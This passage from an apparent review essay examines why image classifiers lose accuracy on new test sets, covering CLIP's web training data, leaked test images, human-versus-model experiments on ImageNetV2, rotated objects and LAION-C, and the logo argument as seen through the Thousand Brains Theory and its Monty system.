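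After the removal, LAION still had far more moderately similar pictures than ImageNet. About 1.6 million LAION pictures came within 10% of the permitted limit on similarity to an ObjectNet picture, compared with about 52,000 in ImageNet. The researchers expect this large and varied group to matter a great deal, but they did not remove it to check. Nobody filtered out LAION's pictures with odd camera angles or unusual rooms, so it is still unknown how much CLIP benefited from training on pictures of chairs lying on their sides.

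These experiments also don't show that the training data are the only cause of the accuracy gap. A different kind of network might have learned to recognise drawings from the 57 million photographs. Adding renditions to the training data helps a network recognise drawings, but doesn't make it better at learning to do so from photographs alone.

### Varying light, material, viewpoint and surroundings

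Web collections differ from ImageNet in too many ways to tell which kind of variety helps. Madan, Li and colleagues therefore varied one property at a time in *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet* (2022). They started from the observation that a child sees a few rooms and objects repeatedly, from many positions and at different times of day, whereas ImageNet typically has one photograph from each of many scenes, with the object large and centered.

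One experiment used computer models of real rooms to render pictures of the furniture under controlled changes of lighting, surface material or viewpoint. Each property had five ranges that did not overlap. For materials, these were five groups of 50 surfaces. Each network trained on pictures from one to four of the ranges and was tested on the fifth. The total number of training pictures stayed the same, so a network trained on more groups of materials saw fewer pictures of each group.

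They ran the same experiment on an existing collection of object photographs, adjusting the white balance to change the light and using style transfer to change the material. The network was a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Change in the test pictures | Rendered rooms: one range → four ranges | Altered photographs: one range → four ranges |
|---|---|---|
| New lighting | 85% → 94% | 93% → 100% |
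| New materials | 64% → 89% | 36% → 96% |
| New viewpoints | 63% → 73% | 46% → 75% |

This experiment isolates the effect of variety better than CLIP does, because the number of pictures and the type of network stayed the same. Increasing variety alone removed most of the errors on new materials. It helped less with new viewpoints, where the network still misclassified about a quarter of the pictures after training on four ranges of viewpoints. That fits the results on ObjectNet, whose unusual rotations and camera angles remain hard for many networks.

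Madan and colleagues also studied the effect of an object's surroundings. They designed a network with two branches, one for a close crop of the object and one for the whole scene. After training on four ranges, it classified 98% of pictures correctly under new lighting, 94% with new materials and 83% from new viewpoints. Standard training without the scene scored 83%, 75% and 79%. The difference can't be credited to context alone, because the new network was also trained to treat different views alike. In a simpler comparison, giving ResNet18 a second branch for the scene raised its accuracy under new lighting from 85% to 95%.

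These gains are consistent with the experiments in which misleading backgrounds caused errors, because Madan and colleagues tested on rooms where the furniture was in its usual surroundings and the context remained a good clue. More varied materials make a network less dependent on one cue, but the extra context from the second branch gives it another cue to depend on, so that branch could lower accuracy on an elephant in a living room.

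### What counts as out-of-distribution for a web-trained model

Whether a test picture is "out-of-distribution" depends on the training data, though people often use the term as a fixed property of a test set. A black-and-white sketch is clearly unusual for a network trained on ImageNet, although at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training pictures are renditions. In LAION the share is between 8% and 14%, so for a model trained on LAION, sketches are a minority within the training distribution, and ImageNet-Sketch measures how well the model handles that minority. ImageNet is also not CLIP's training distribution, so CLIP's drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet is a difference between two collections that both come from outside its training data.

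Removing a whole kind of picture requires defining it. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues wondered whether photographs of tattoos should count as sketches, and noted that it is even less clear what kind of picture ImageNet-A represents. Their 2024 definition, based on texture, suits drawings but would not identify unusual viewpoints. *OODBench* (2026), a test for vision-language models, likewise advises researchers in specialised fields to redefine the types of OOD picture for their own field.

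One of the benchmark's examples is a skateboard shaped like a cake. The evidence from the benchmark suggests that models fail on such pictures because the pictures differ from the usual combinations of image and text in training. This is plausible, but scoring models help to select the pictures, so the selection may explain some of the link between unusual pictures and failures, as on ImageNet-A.

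Companies often don't publish their training data, and OpenAI did not release CLIP's. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a high score on ImageNet-R comes from an ability to handle new styles or from millions of paintings in the training set. One response is to test models on images that are rare even on the web, such as the artificially distorted ones in LAION-C.

### Leaked test images

Web-scale training also makes overfitting a concern again, because test images can end up in the training set. A model may then memorize the labels of those images, which inflates its score just as repeated tuning to the test set would. Leaked ImageNet validation images raise the benchmark score and so widen the drop in accuracy, while leaked sketches raise the score on the new set and narrow the drop.

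Test images that leaked into LAION-400M mostly reduce the drop in accuracy, because the dataset contains near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch but only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation images. If CLIP's accuracy on the copied sketches fell from 69% to 35%, its accuracy on sketches with no close match, its ImageNet-Sketch score would fall by about one point. Even if CLIP got every copied sketch right purely from memory, its score without the copies would be 3 points lower, a loss far smaller than its lead over ImageNet-trained networks.

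ImageNet's training set also contains near-copies of 1,336 validation images, or 2.7%. A network with 76% accuracy would probably have labelled about three-quarters of those images correctly without the copies, so the copies add at most about 0.6 points to its score. They therefore explain very little of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet, whose images have no near-copies in either training collection.

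The choice of training data can give a model information about a test set even if no test images are copied. In the 2023 study, the researchers kept the 100 million LAION pictures most similar to six ImageNet-related test sets. CLIP trained on them averaged 50.7% on those six sets, as much as when trained on all 200 million. It averaged 43.7% when trained on 100 million pictures chosen by a general method for removing redundant ones. The researchers made this selection to study what drives generalisation and don't recommend it as a general filter. In several cases, such filtering lowered accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers. If a company filters its training data by benchmark results, its scores may overstate how well the model does elsewhere, even if the company deletes every copied test image.

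Recent work suggests that leaks are harder to rule out for models that answer questions about pictures. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (2025), Park, Cai and colleagues deliberately trained open vision-language models on popular benchmarks. Existing methods for detecting this contamination either failed or gave inconsistent results. Changing the meaning of the test items in controlled ways exposed it more reliably, because the contaminated models did poorly on the changed versions. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) studies the same problem in medicine.

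A contaminated model that fails on altered test items has overfit in a strict sense, because it learned answers to particular items that don't carry over to similar ones. This doesn't explain why ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 did badly on new photographs, because their training set was known and contained few copies of the test images. For a current model with undisclosed training data, leaked answers could explain part of a drop between a public benchmark and a new test set, but outsiders can't reliably work out how much.

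## Humans and models tested on the same images

Training on more varied pictures makes classifiers more accurate on new test sets, but part of the original drop in accuracy could still come from harder pictures. Testing people on the same pictures helps check this. If people lose as much accuracy as models do on the new test set, its pictures are probably harder for anyone, but if people lose none, the pictures still contain enough information to classify them and the drop comes from a weakness in the models.

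This control tests only whether the pictures are harder. It can't detect inflated scores on the old test set, so the human results have to be combined with the earlier evidence that overfitting to the test set raises ImageNet scores by a few points at most.

### Trained labellers on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

Few people could use ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include 118 breeds of dog, without practice. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent about a year preparing a fair test for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They began with the scoring, because 18.2% of the validation images have more than one correct label. One picture labelled "picket fence" shows a bridegroom and a woman in a gown in front of the fence. Three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images, and marked each one right or wrong. They then used multi-label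 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any label marked right for that image.

Five of the researchers then trained as labellers on other ImageNet validation images. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. Over 28 days, each labelled the same 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, in random order.

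| Who or what classified the pictures | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp, a network from 2019 | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
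| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

Models lost 5 to 8 points, while the five people lost about half a point on average. The models' drop is smaller than the 11 to 14 points that Recht and colleagues reported, partly because multi-label accuracy doesn't penalise a model for naming another object in the picture.

People who score about 95% would lose fewer points than ResNet-50 from the same increase in difficulty, but this effect is too small to explain the difference. Converted to positions on a normal curve, AdvProp's accuracy fell by 0.33 standard deviations. The same fall would have lowered the five people's accuracy by about 4 points on average. With 1,000 pictures from each set, chance could hide a loss of a point or two, but is unlikely to hide a loss of 4.

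Labellers A, B and C had seen the test pictures during the review, so they waited six months before they began training. D and E had never seen the pictures, and their scores dropped by about as much as the others'. After the test, all five reviewed the new answers, including their own, which may have raised their scores slightly. Any increase would have affected both test sets, so it is unlikely to have hidden a drop.

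The new pictures are probably less typical of their classes, but a careful person can still identify them about as often as the old ones. That would reconcile these results with the finding by Engstrom and colleagues that about 8 of the 12 points lost on ImageNetV2 come from pictures that annotators accept less readily. Crowd workers picking out examples of a class could easily pass over an atypical one, while the trained labellers studied the pictures one by one and could look things up.

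People made most of their mistakes on closely related animals. On the 590 object classes, the best labeller was right more than 99% of the time on both test sets, while the best network scored 95% on ImageNet and 89% on ImageNetV2. Shankar and colleagues conclude that a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets, since people are. The sample was small and unusual, with only five labellers, all of whom co-wrote the study, but it would be hard to recruit many others because labellers have to learn 1,000 classes.

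### Noise, blur and other distortions

ImageNetV2 differs only slightly from ImageNet. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested much larger changes. They applied twelve kinds of distortion to ImageNet pictures, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, and collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory. Most of the experiments had five or six participants. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. Participants then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The researchers also tested three networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet), adding up the probabilities each network assigned to the ImageNet classes within each category.

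People and networks did about equally well on black-and-white and false-colour pictures. People did better on the other distortions, slightly for low contrast and by a large margin for noise, blur and rotation. The networks' wrong answers also favoured certain categories more than people's did. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture "bottle", whereas people's wrong answers were spread across the categories.

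The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on distorted pictures. A network trained on one kind of distortion did better than people on new pictures with the same distortion. At a medium level of uniform noise, people were right 46% of the time, while a network trained on that noise was right more than 70% of the time. But training on one distortion rarely helped with another. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to a person, but a network trained on either kind scored about 6% on the other, close to chance. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise scored only 11% to 14% on the kind left out.

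Overfitting to the training set can't explain this failure, because the networks were very accurate on new pictures with the familiar noise. The experiment also shows that this type of network can recognise objects through strong noise. But the networks lacked people's ability to cope with a kind of noise that wasn't in their training images.

### Larger training sets and different mistakes

Three years later, the gap in accuracy had mostly closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, and recorded 85,120 answers. They kept the 16 categories and the 200-millisecond limit. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. Larger training sets helped more than new types of network or new training methods, and a vision transformer trained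 on 14 million pictures was more accurate than people on average.

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that people and models recognise objects in the same way, so the researchers also checked whether they failed on the same pictures. Their measure is called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which two observers agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent, given their accuracies p₁ and p₂. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance. Two observers who are each 95% accurate should agree on 90.5% of pictures by chance. If half of each one's mistakes fall on the same pictures, they agree on 95%, and κ is 0.47. By this formula, the ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues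 compared had a κ of about 0.6.

Most models in the 2021 study also made mistakes that were similar to one another's but different from people's. On five of the 17 sets (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), people were still more accurate than the models, and the more accurate models made more human-like mistakes. On the other twelve, the best models were more accurate than people, but the more accurate models did not make more human-like mistakes. CLIP's mistakes were the most human-like overall. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, was more accurate than people but made quite different mistakes.

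Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models fail on the same pictures because they learn the same shortcuts from similar training data. As evidence, they found that two very different networks trained on the same pictures shared more mistakes than two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a repainted version of it. Training data therefore seems to affect which pictures a model gets wrong more than network design does, as one would expect if the models overfit in the loose sense.

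Part of the gain in accuracy may come from training on images with the same distortions. The researchers thought CLIP's training data probably included many black-and-white and low-contrast pictures, but probably not the strangest distortions.

### Viewing time as a measure of difficulty

When nearly everyone recognises a picture correctly, the time they need is a better measure of its difficulty than their accuracy. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), define a picture's minimum viewing time as the shortest exposure at which at least half of viewers can name the object. They took 50 kinds of household object found in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, and cropped 2,500 pictures from each dataset to the object. Online workers saw each picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing.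 The workers then chose from the 50 names with no time limit.

Seven people saw each picture at each exposure time, and nobody saw the same picture twice. After the researchers removed faulty pictures, 4,771 remained, with 200,382 answers. Pictures that people recognised at once were mostly typical examples of their class. Those that took longer to recognise often had awkward lighting, partly hidden objects or some blur.

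Most pictures in both datasets were easy. According to Mayo and colleagues, nearly 90% of benchmark performance comes from pictures that are easy for people. The average score on such a test set is therefore a poor measure of performance on hard pictures. If 90% of the pictures are easy, a model that gains 10 points on the hard ones raises its overall score by only 1 point. Most of the models in the study did much worse on pictures that people needed longer to recognise, but people in a supervised laboratory were nearly always right about even the hardest pictures when they had 10 seconds.

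The study also helps explain the drop on ObjectNet. People found the cropped ObjectNet pictures about as easy as the cropped ImageNet ones and were equally accurate on both. Models did worse on ObjectNet, and the gap was wider for hard pictures than for easy ones. A general difference in difficulty therefore doesn't explain the 25 to 35 points that networks from the 2010s still lost after Borji cropped the pictures. But cropping removes clutter, so the study doesn't show that whole ObjectNet pictures are as easy for people as whole ImageNet ones. Borji said he had to study many of the whole ObjectNet pictures carefully, perhaps because he had to find the right object in a messy room.

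CLIP behaved more like people than the other models did. Its larger versions narrowed the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on both easy and hard pictures, while most other families of models improved mainly on the easy ones. Mayo and colleagues don't know why CLIP differs.

Minimum viewing time is an imprecise measure. Many home monitors showed the shortest flashes for about twice as long as intended, and accuracy at 17 milliseconds was half as high in the laboratory as online. Accuracy at 10 seconds was about 10 points higher in the laboratory, probably because people there were less distracted. Still, minimum viewing time partly predicts which pictures are hard for networks. A ResNet-50 learned pictures later in training if people needed longer to recognise them, and smaller pixel changes were enough to make it mislabel them.

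### Objects in unusual poses

ObjectNet varies the room, the camera angle and the rotation of the object together. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, changed only the rotation. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object from ImageNet without a background, both upright and rotated. People and AI systems had to choose between two names for each picture, such as "stretcher" and "matchstick", so guessing would score 50%. Twenty-four people first saw each picture for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and later saw the same pictures without a time limit.

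| Who or what classified the pictures | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

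With enough time, people recognised the rotated objects as well as the upright ones, while the five networks' accuracy fell by over 30 points. If the networks either recognised an object or guessed, their 67.1% accuracy means they recognised only about a third of the rotated objects. SWAG had trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, so a very large training set was not enough to prevent the drop. The networks still scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures was not the main problem.

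The choice of images exaggerates the networks' disadvantage. Another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified nearly half of the rotated objects in the test, compared with only 14.5% of random poses in an earlier study. The five networks averaged 54.2% on the poses that EfficientNet got wrong and 80.0% on those it got right. Weighting the two groups to match random poses would raise the networks' average from 67% to about 76%. The wrong name was also usually EfficientNet's top wrong guess, and similar networks tend to make the same mistakes. But people were nearly 100% accurate on both groups, so a large gap remains even on the poses EfficientNet classified correctly.

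When people saw a rotated object for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks. Their accuracy rose by 19 points when the viewing time increased from 40 to 150 milliseconds, which is still too short for eye movements to explain all the gain. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may need the extra time to gather evidence, or to send signals back and forth between visual areas. The five networks process each picture in a single pass, so they can't spend longer on a difficult one.

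People who saw the images for 40 milliseconds scored about as well as the networks but made different mistakes. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while three of the four people who saw that picture for 40 milliseconds got it right. People more often confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, whereas the networks could use the pattern on the jellyfish. This fits the earlier evidence that people depend more on shape and networks more on texture.

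Gemini 1.5 Flash is an important exception. It came within about a point of people, and outsiders can't tell why. It may have used the two names to reconsider the picture, as people can, or trained on more pictures of rotated objects. It could also have seen some of the objects' computer models in training, since they were available online.

### Distortions that favour models

A test with distortions that are rare on the web can show whether models gained accuracy in the 2021 study only because they had already seen similar ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six for this purpose:

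- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is a different picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips and separates the colours.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers parts of it with patches of other pictures.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

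Each distortion comes in five strengths, and the pictures fall into 16 broad classes. Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers in a dark laboratory. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and another 2 seconds to answer, and earned a bonus for high accuracy.

The best of the 58 models did far better than the best person on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. The best model and the best person did about equally well on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, though people beat every model at the highest strength of Vertical Lines. Many models did much worse than the best ones, and people outperformed most models on Mosaic and Glitched images.

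Each student answered about 600 questions. If everyone saw all six distortions at all five strengths, each student saw only about 20 pictures per combination, so the best person's score at any one strength was partly luck. That luck would favour people, so it can't explain why models did better.

It is less certain how unfamiliar the distortions were to the models. Li and colleagues used the features of a CLIP network to measure how far each test set was from LAION's pictures, and got a distance of about 70 for LAION-C, compared with 40 for the older distortions in ImageNet-C. They also argue that LAION-C must be further from the training data because models do worse on it, but models would also do worse if the pictures were just harder. Even so, few web pictures look like LAION-C's, so familiarity probably doesn't explain all of the best models' success.

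The models were again highly accurate, but their mistakes were not human-like. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues think the models probably used many cues, including the background. When stickers cover most of a boat, for example, a patch of water may be enough for a model to answer correctly.

### How both results can hold

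People did better than models on rotated objects but not on most of the LAION-C distortions. Lack of time doesn't explain the difference, because people had 2.5 seconds to look at each LAION-C image and took only about 2 seconds on average to recognise the rotated objects when they had no time limit.

A sticker or a bright square leaves the visible parts of an object where they were, so a model can still use them to identify it. Turning a chair so that its legs face the camera changes its whole outline and hides some parts. People have seen chairs from many sides, whereas photographs on the web mostly show them upright. Chairs made of tiny unrelated pictures are rare in both people's experience and models' training data, so everyday experience helps people less with those images.

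The choice of models matters too. Li and colleagues emphasise the best of 58 models on each distortion, while the average for rotated objects covers five networks. The two studies' results look much more alike if we compare only the best model in each with people, since Gemini 1.5 Flash almost matched people on rotated objects. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 96.6% on rotated objects, was among the models that had considerable trouble with LAION-C. A model can be about as good as people with one kind of change and much worse with another, so no single comparison shows whether models generalise as well as people do.

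The newest models in these two studies date from 2024, so the findings may not hold for current models, which score much higher on many other tests.

### What makes a comparison fair

How long people should see each image depends on the purpose of the test. Geirhos and colleagues showed images for only 200 milliseconds in 2018 and 2021 to limit the brain's use of feedback, because most networks process an image in a single pass. This is sensible for comparing the first stage of human vision with such a network. But people might recognise an image they missed if they could look for longer, so these experiments can't show that an image lacks the information needed to classify it. When the test is meant to control for difficulty, people should have as long as they need, as the trained labellers did with ImageNetV2.

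The response format also affects the result. With 1,000 classes, people lose points for not knowing dog breeds, which has little to do with how well they see. Sixteen broad categories avoid this problem but hide any confusion between similar classes. A choice between two names lets people look at the picture again with both possibilities in mind. A standard network can't do this, because the researchers compare the scores it has already given the two names. Chat models can use the names, but their accuracy depends on the wording of the question. On the rotated objects that EfficientNet had misclassified, a different wording raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 78% and lowered Gemini's from 95% to 91%.

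Lifetime experience is harder to equalise. People have spent years watching objects turn, move into shadow and disappear behind other things, whereas ImageNet has 1.2 million still pictures. People also have no special familiarity with ImageNet's photographs, so they have less of an advantage to lose on a new test set. Shankar and colleagues similarly say that the usual tests may favour models, which train on one particular distribution. But this lack of familiarity can't be the only reason people did as well on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet. CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labels either, and OpenAI's small version still lost 7 points on ImageNetV2 in ordinary accuracy.

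Familiarity also cannot explain everything that people do well. Few of the people tested in 2018 could have seen anything like some of the distortions before, yet they recognised many of the objects. The researchers compare this to a carnival, where someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise things through it. But that person already knows what the objects look like and has seen things through rain, snow and leaves. A fairer test would use symbols new to both people and models, and show both the same few examples.

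## The argument from recognising a logo in a new scene

Someone who has learned a company's logo can usually recognise it on a mug, a shop wall or a stranger's shirt. Examples like this suggest to some people that image classifiers lack an ability people have, and that "overfitting" is the wrong word for their failures. The argument rarely appears in full, but it has roughly these steps:

1. A person who has learned a logo recognises it on objects and in scenes they have never seen before.
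2. The person needs no sample of such scenes to do this.
3. So this is not generalisation within a distribution that the person has sampled.
4. A model that has learned to recognise something but fails to recognise it in new scenes lacks this ability.
5. So the model has not merely overfitted.

Madan makes a broader claim of this kind in a Harvard thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, calling OOD generalisation the Achilles heel of modern AI and contrasting it with the way biological systems adapt to new situations. A forum user describes a closer match, a thought experiment, in *Potential Conflict in Thousand Brains Theory*. Someone learns a new logo using one part of the retina and then sees it with a part that has never received its image. The user assumes that the person would recognise the logo at once, and asks how the Thousand Brains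 Theory could explain this. That theory is also the most developed account of how people might separate a logo from its surroundings.

### Separate models for the logo and the cup

Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, propose that the brain stores a logo and a cup as separate models and then links them. They describe the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as many copies of a small unit called a cortical column. They suggest that every column learns whole objects by combining what it senses with information about how the eye or finger is moving, whereas in the usual account of vision, early regions detect edges and only later regions recognise whole objects. Each model has its own reference frame, a coordinate system fixed to the object, so the handle of a cup keeps the same coordinates when the cup turns.

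Suppose someone who already knows a logo sees it on a cup for the first time. According to the theory, one column recognises the logo while another, in a higher region, recognises the cup at the same spot. The lower column signals that there is a logo at this place on the cup, and the higher column signals which part of the logo to expect there. The brain only has to link its existing models of the logo and the cup, which would explain why a few glances are enough to learn the combination.

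Hawkins and colleagues first assumed that the brain stores one position, orientation and size for the whole logo on a cup. They rejected this because people quickly learn a logo that bends in the middle or grows larger towards one end. They now propose that the brain stores the link between logo and cup point by point, with a separate orientation and scale at each point. Both are relative to the cup, so they stay the same when the cup turns or moves further away. They think that the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, calculates these values. They have no detailed proposal for how it finds the relative orientation, and they call their account of scale a best guess.

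The theory distinguishes recognising a logo from knowing which object carries it, and the logo argument depends only on the first. A column that has learned the logo has no information about whether it is on a cup or a hat, so it can recognise the logo on either. Knowing that a particular cup carries the logo, and predicting what will come into view as the cup turns, requires new links for each combination of logo and object.

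### What Monty can do

The Thousand Brains Project, the organisation behind the theory, has built a system called Monty on the same principles. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested it on 77 household objects in a simulator in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. Monty senses one small patch of an object at a time, along with the distance to it. For each patch it stores the location, the surface's orientation and features such as colour, all in the object's own coordinates.

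To recognise an object, Monty keeps a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation R and a position x on that object. When the sensor moves by v, Monty updates the position in each hypothesis to x + R⁻¹v. It then compares what it senses with what it has stored for that position, and adjusts the evidence for the hypothesis. It also calculates possible rotations directly. If the patch it senses has orientation R_seen and a stored patch has orientation R_stored, the two match only if the object's rotation is R_seen · R_stored⁻¹. Its hypotheses can therefore include rotations that never occurred in training.

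The table gives its results in the simulator, along with older results on real images from the Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments*.

| Test | Number of objects | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, rotations used in training | 77 | 98.6% |
| Simulator, noisy sensors | 77 | 95.1% |
| Simulator, new rotations | 77 | 93.0% |
| Simulator, noise, new rotations and every surface the same blue | 77 | 73.1% |
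| Real images, normal conditions | 12 | 72.9% |
| Real images, bright light | 12 | 43.8% |
| Real images, another object alongside | 12 | 43.8% |
| Real images, hand covering part of the object | 12 | 39.6% |
| Real images, dim light | 12 | 35.4% |

Monty was trained on only 14 rotations of each object, so 93% accuracy at new rotations is a good result. But it had information that an ordinary image classifier lacks, including depth, its own exact movements and, during training, the rotation of each object. It was also tested only on the 77 objects it had learned, not on other mugs or bowls.

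The real images are closer to the situation in the logo argument, and Monty did much worse on them when a hand or a second object was in view. With 48 images per condition, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the drop from normal conditions is clear but the differences among the four harder conditions are not. Some of the difficulty came from the set-up, because Monty had learned the objects from scans in the simulator and each image showed a single view, so it could not move around the object.

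These tests provide little evidence about logos, because Monty relies mainly on three-dimensional shape. A mismatch in surface orientation can lower the evidence for a hypothesis, but a mismatch in colour can't. A flat label has the same surface orientation everywhere, so Monty would have to tell logos apart mainly by colour. Making every surface blue would have erased any printed logo. In *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*, an undergraduate researcher reported that Monty recognised upright characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, but misclassified almost all rotated ones. This is one user's experience, and a set-up mistake could explain it, but flat characters are more like logos than mugs are.

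The August 2026 revision of Hawkins and colleagues' paper still lists learning compositional objects (objects made up of other objects) among the ideas that nobody has yet tested in a computational model. That may be slightly out of date, because the team now has a first dataset for such tests and keeps performance figures for it, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects*. The plan was to teach Monty mugs, bowls and logos separately and then test it on mugs and bowls with logos on them, including a logo with a 90-degree bend halfway along. In a recorded meeting from January 2026, the Thousand Brains Project's *2026/01* (2026), the team was still discussing whether to write a paper about compositional models. So far, Monty provides better evidence about recognising rotated objects than about recognising logos in new places.

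### What people learn from one look

The forum user assumed that people would recognise a new logo anywhere on the retina. Han, Poggio and colleagues (2020) tested something similar in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*. They flashed Korean letters at people unfamiliar with them and tested whether they could recognise a letter at a different size or position. After seeing a letter once, people recognised it well at other sizes but less well at other positions. How well they recognised it at a new position depended on the letter's size and where it appeared.

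This limit rarely matters in daily life because people look directly at whatever they want to identify. But recognition that feels immediate may depend on first bringing the logo to the centre of vision, so the forum user's assumption is only partly right.

The result for size is more favourable to the logo argument, because the participants had not seen the new letters at several sizes. Han and colleagues concluded that models of human vision should have tolerance to size built in. If they are right, part of the ability does not come from sampling scenes. However, all the participants had spent their lives watching other letters and shapes grow and shrink with distance, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they were born with this tolerance or learned it from other things.

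*How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared how adults and a large set of computer models learn new three-dimensional objects from pictures. Each model used a fixed network to turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and learned the new objects by adjusting only a simple final layer. Models with features from deep networks predicted people's learning surprisingly well, though none accounted for all of it.

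An adult learning a logo may therefore do something similar, learning only a simple rule that uses visual features acquired years earlier. That would make the ability less mysterious but still not easy to copy, because the rule works only if the features already separate the objects. ResNet-152's features evidently did not do so when Barbu and colleagues retrained its last layer on ObjectNet.

Recognising a logo may require having learned less about it than it seems to. Apple's logo is one of the best known in the world, but *People are hopeless at drawing the Apple logo* (Jarrett, 2015) describes research in which frequent exposure made people confident that they remembered it without making their recall accurate. Most people evidently know enough to tell the logo from other companies' logos, but not enough to reproduce it. Everyday experience is also a poor guide to how often people recognise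 logos, because they don't notice the ones they fail to recognise.

### A new scene is not always a new distribution

The weakest step in the argument is treating new scenes as a new distribution. Nearly all of ImageNet's validation photographs also show scenes that are missing from the training set, and classifiers label most of them correctly, but that is still generalisation within a distribution. Likewise, recognising a logo on an unfamiliar mug shows generalisation to a new distribution only if logos on mugs, walls and shirts fall outside the person's past experience.

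Most adults have seen thousands of other patterns wrapped around cups, stretched over cloth, faded by sunlight and half hidden behind a sleeve. A new logo on a shirt is a new pattern changed in a familiar way. If the distribution covers all combinations of patterns and scenes, the logo on the shirt is another draw from it, and Premise 3 is probably false. If the distribution covers only scenes that contain this logo, the person has no sample from it, and Premise 3 is true.

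The experiments that removed pictures from CLIP's training data did not settle whether CLIP could recognise a sketched dog after seeing only photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. Doing so would be much like recognising a known logo the first time it appears on a shirt.

Premise 2, that people need no sample of scenes, also depends on how they first saw the logo. Someone who sees it alone on a white page knows exactly what belongs to it, but someone who has seen it only on a red can may not know whether the red is part of it. The Thousand Brains Project wants to teach Monty objects in isolation first for a related reason. It holds that an object is hard to separate from its surroundings without handling it or seeing it in enough different contexts. It compares this to reading, where children learn single letters before they combine them into words. People who are never shown the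 logo by itself may also need a sample of scenes.

### Why a logo is easier than a chair

A logo is a fixed pattern, usually flat, and its designers want people to recognise it. These properties make the task much easier than recognising a category. For an ideal camera, a point (x, y) on a flat logo appears in a photograph at

x' = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y' = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

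The eight numbers a to h can describe how the logo looks to a camera at any distance, angle or rotation. Four matching points determine all eight, as long as no three lie on a line. If a program finds 20 details in a photograph that seem to match the logo, it can work out the view from four of them and then check whether the other 16 are where they should be. The program needs one clean copy of the logo and no training on scenes.

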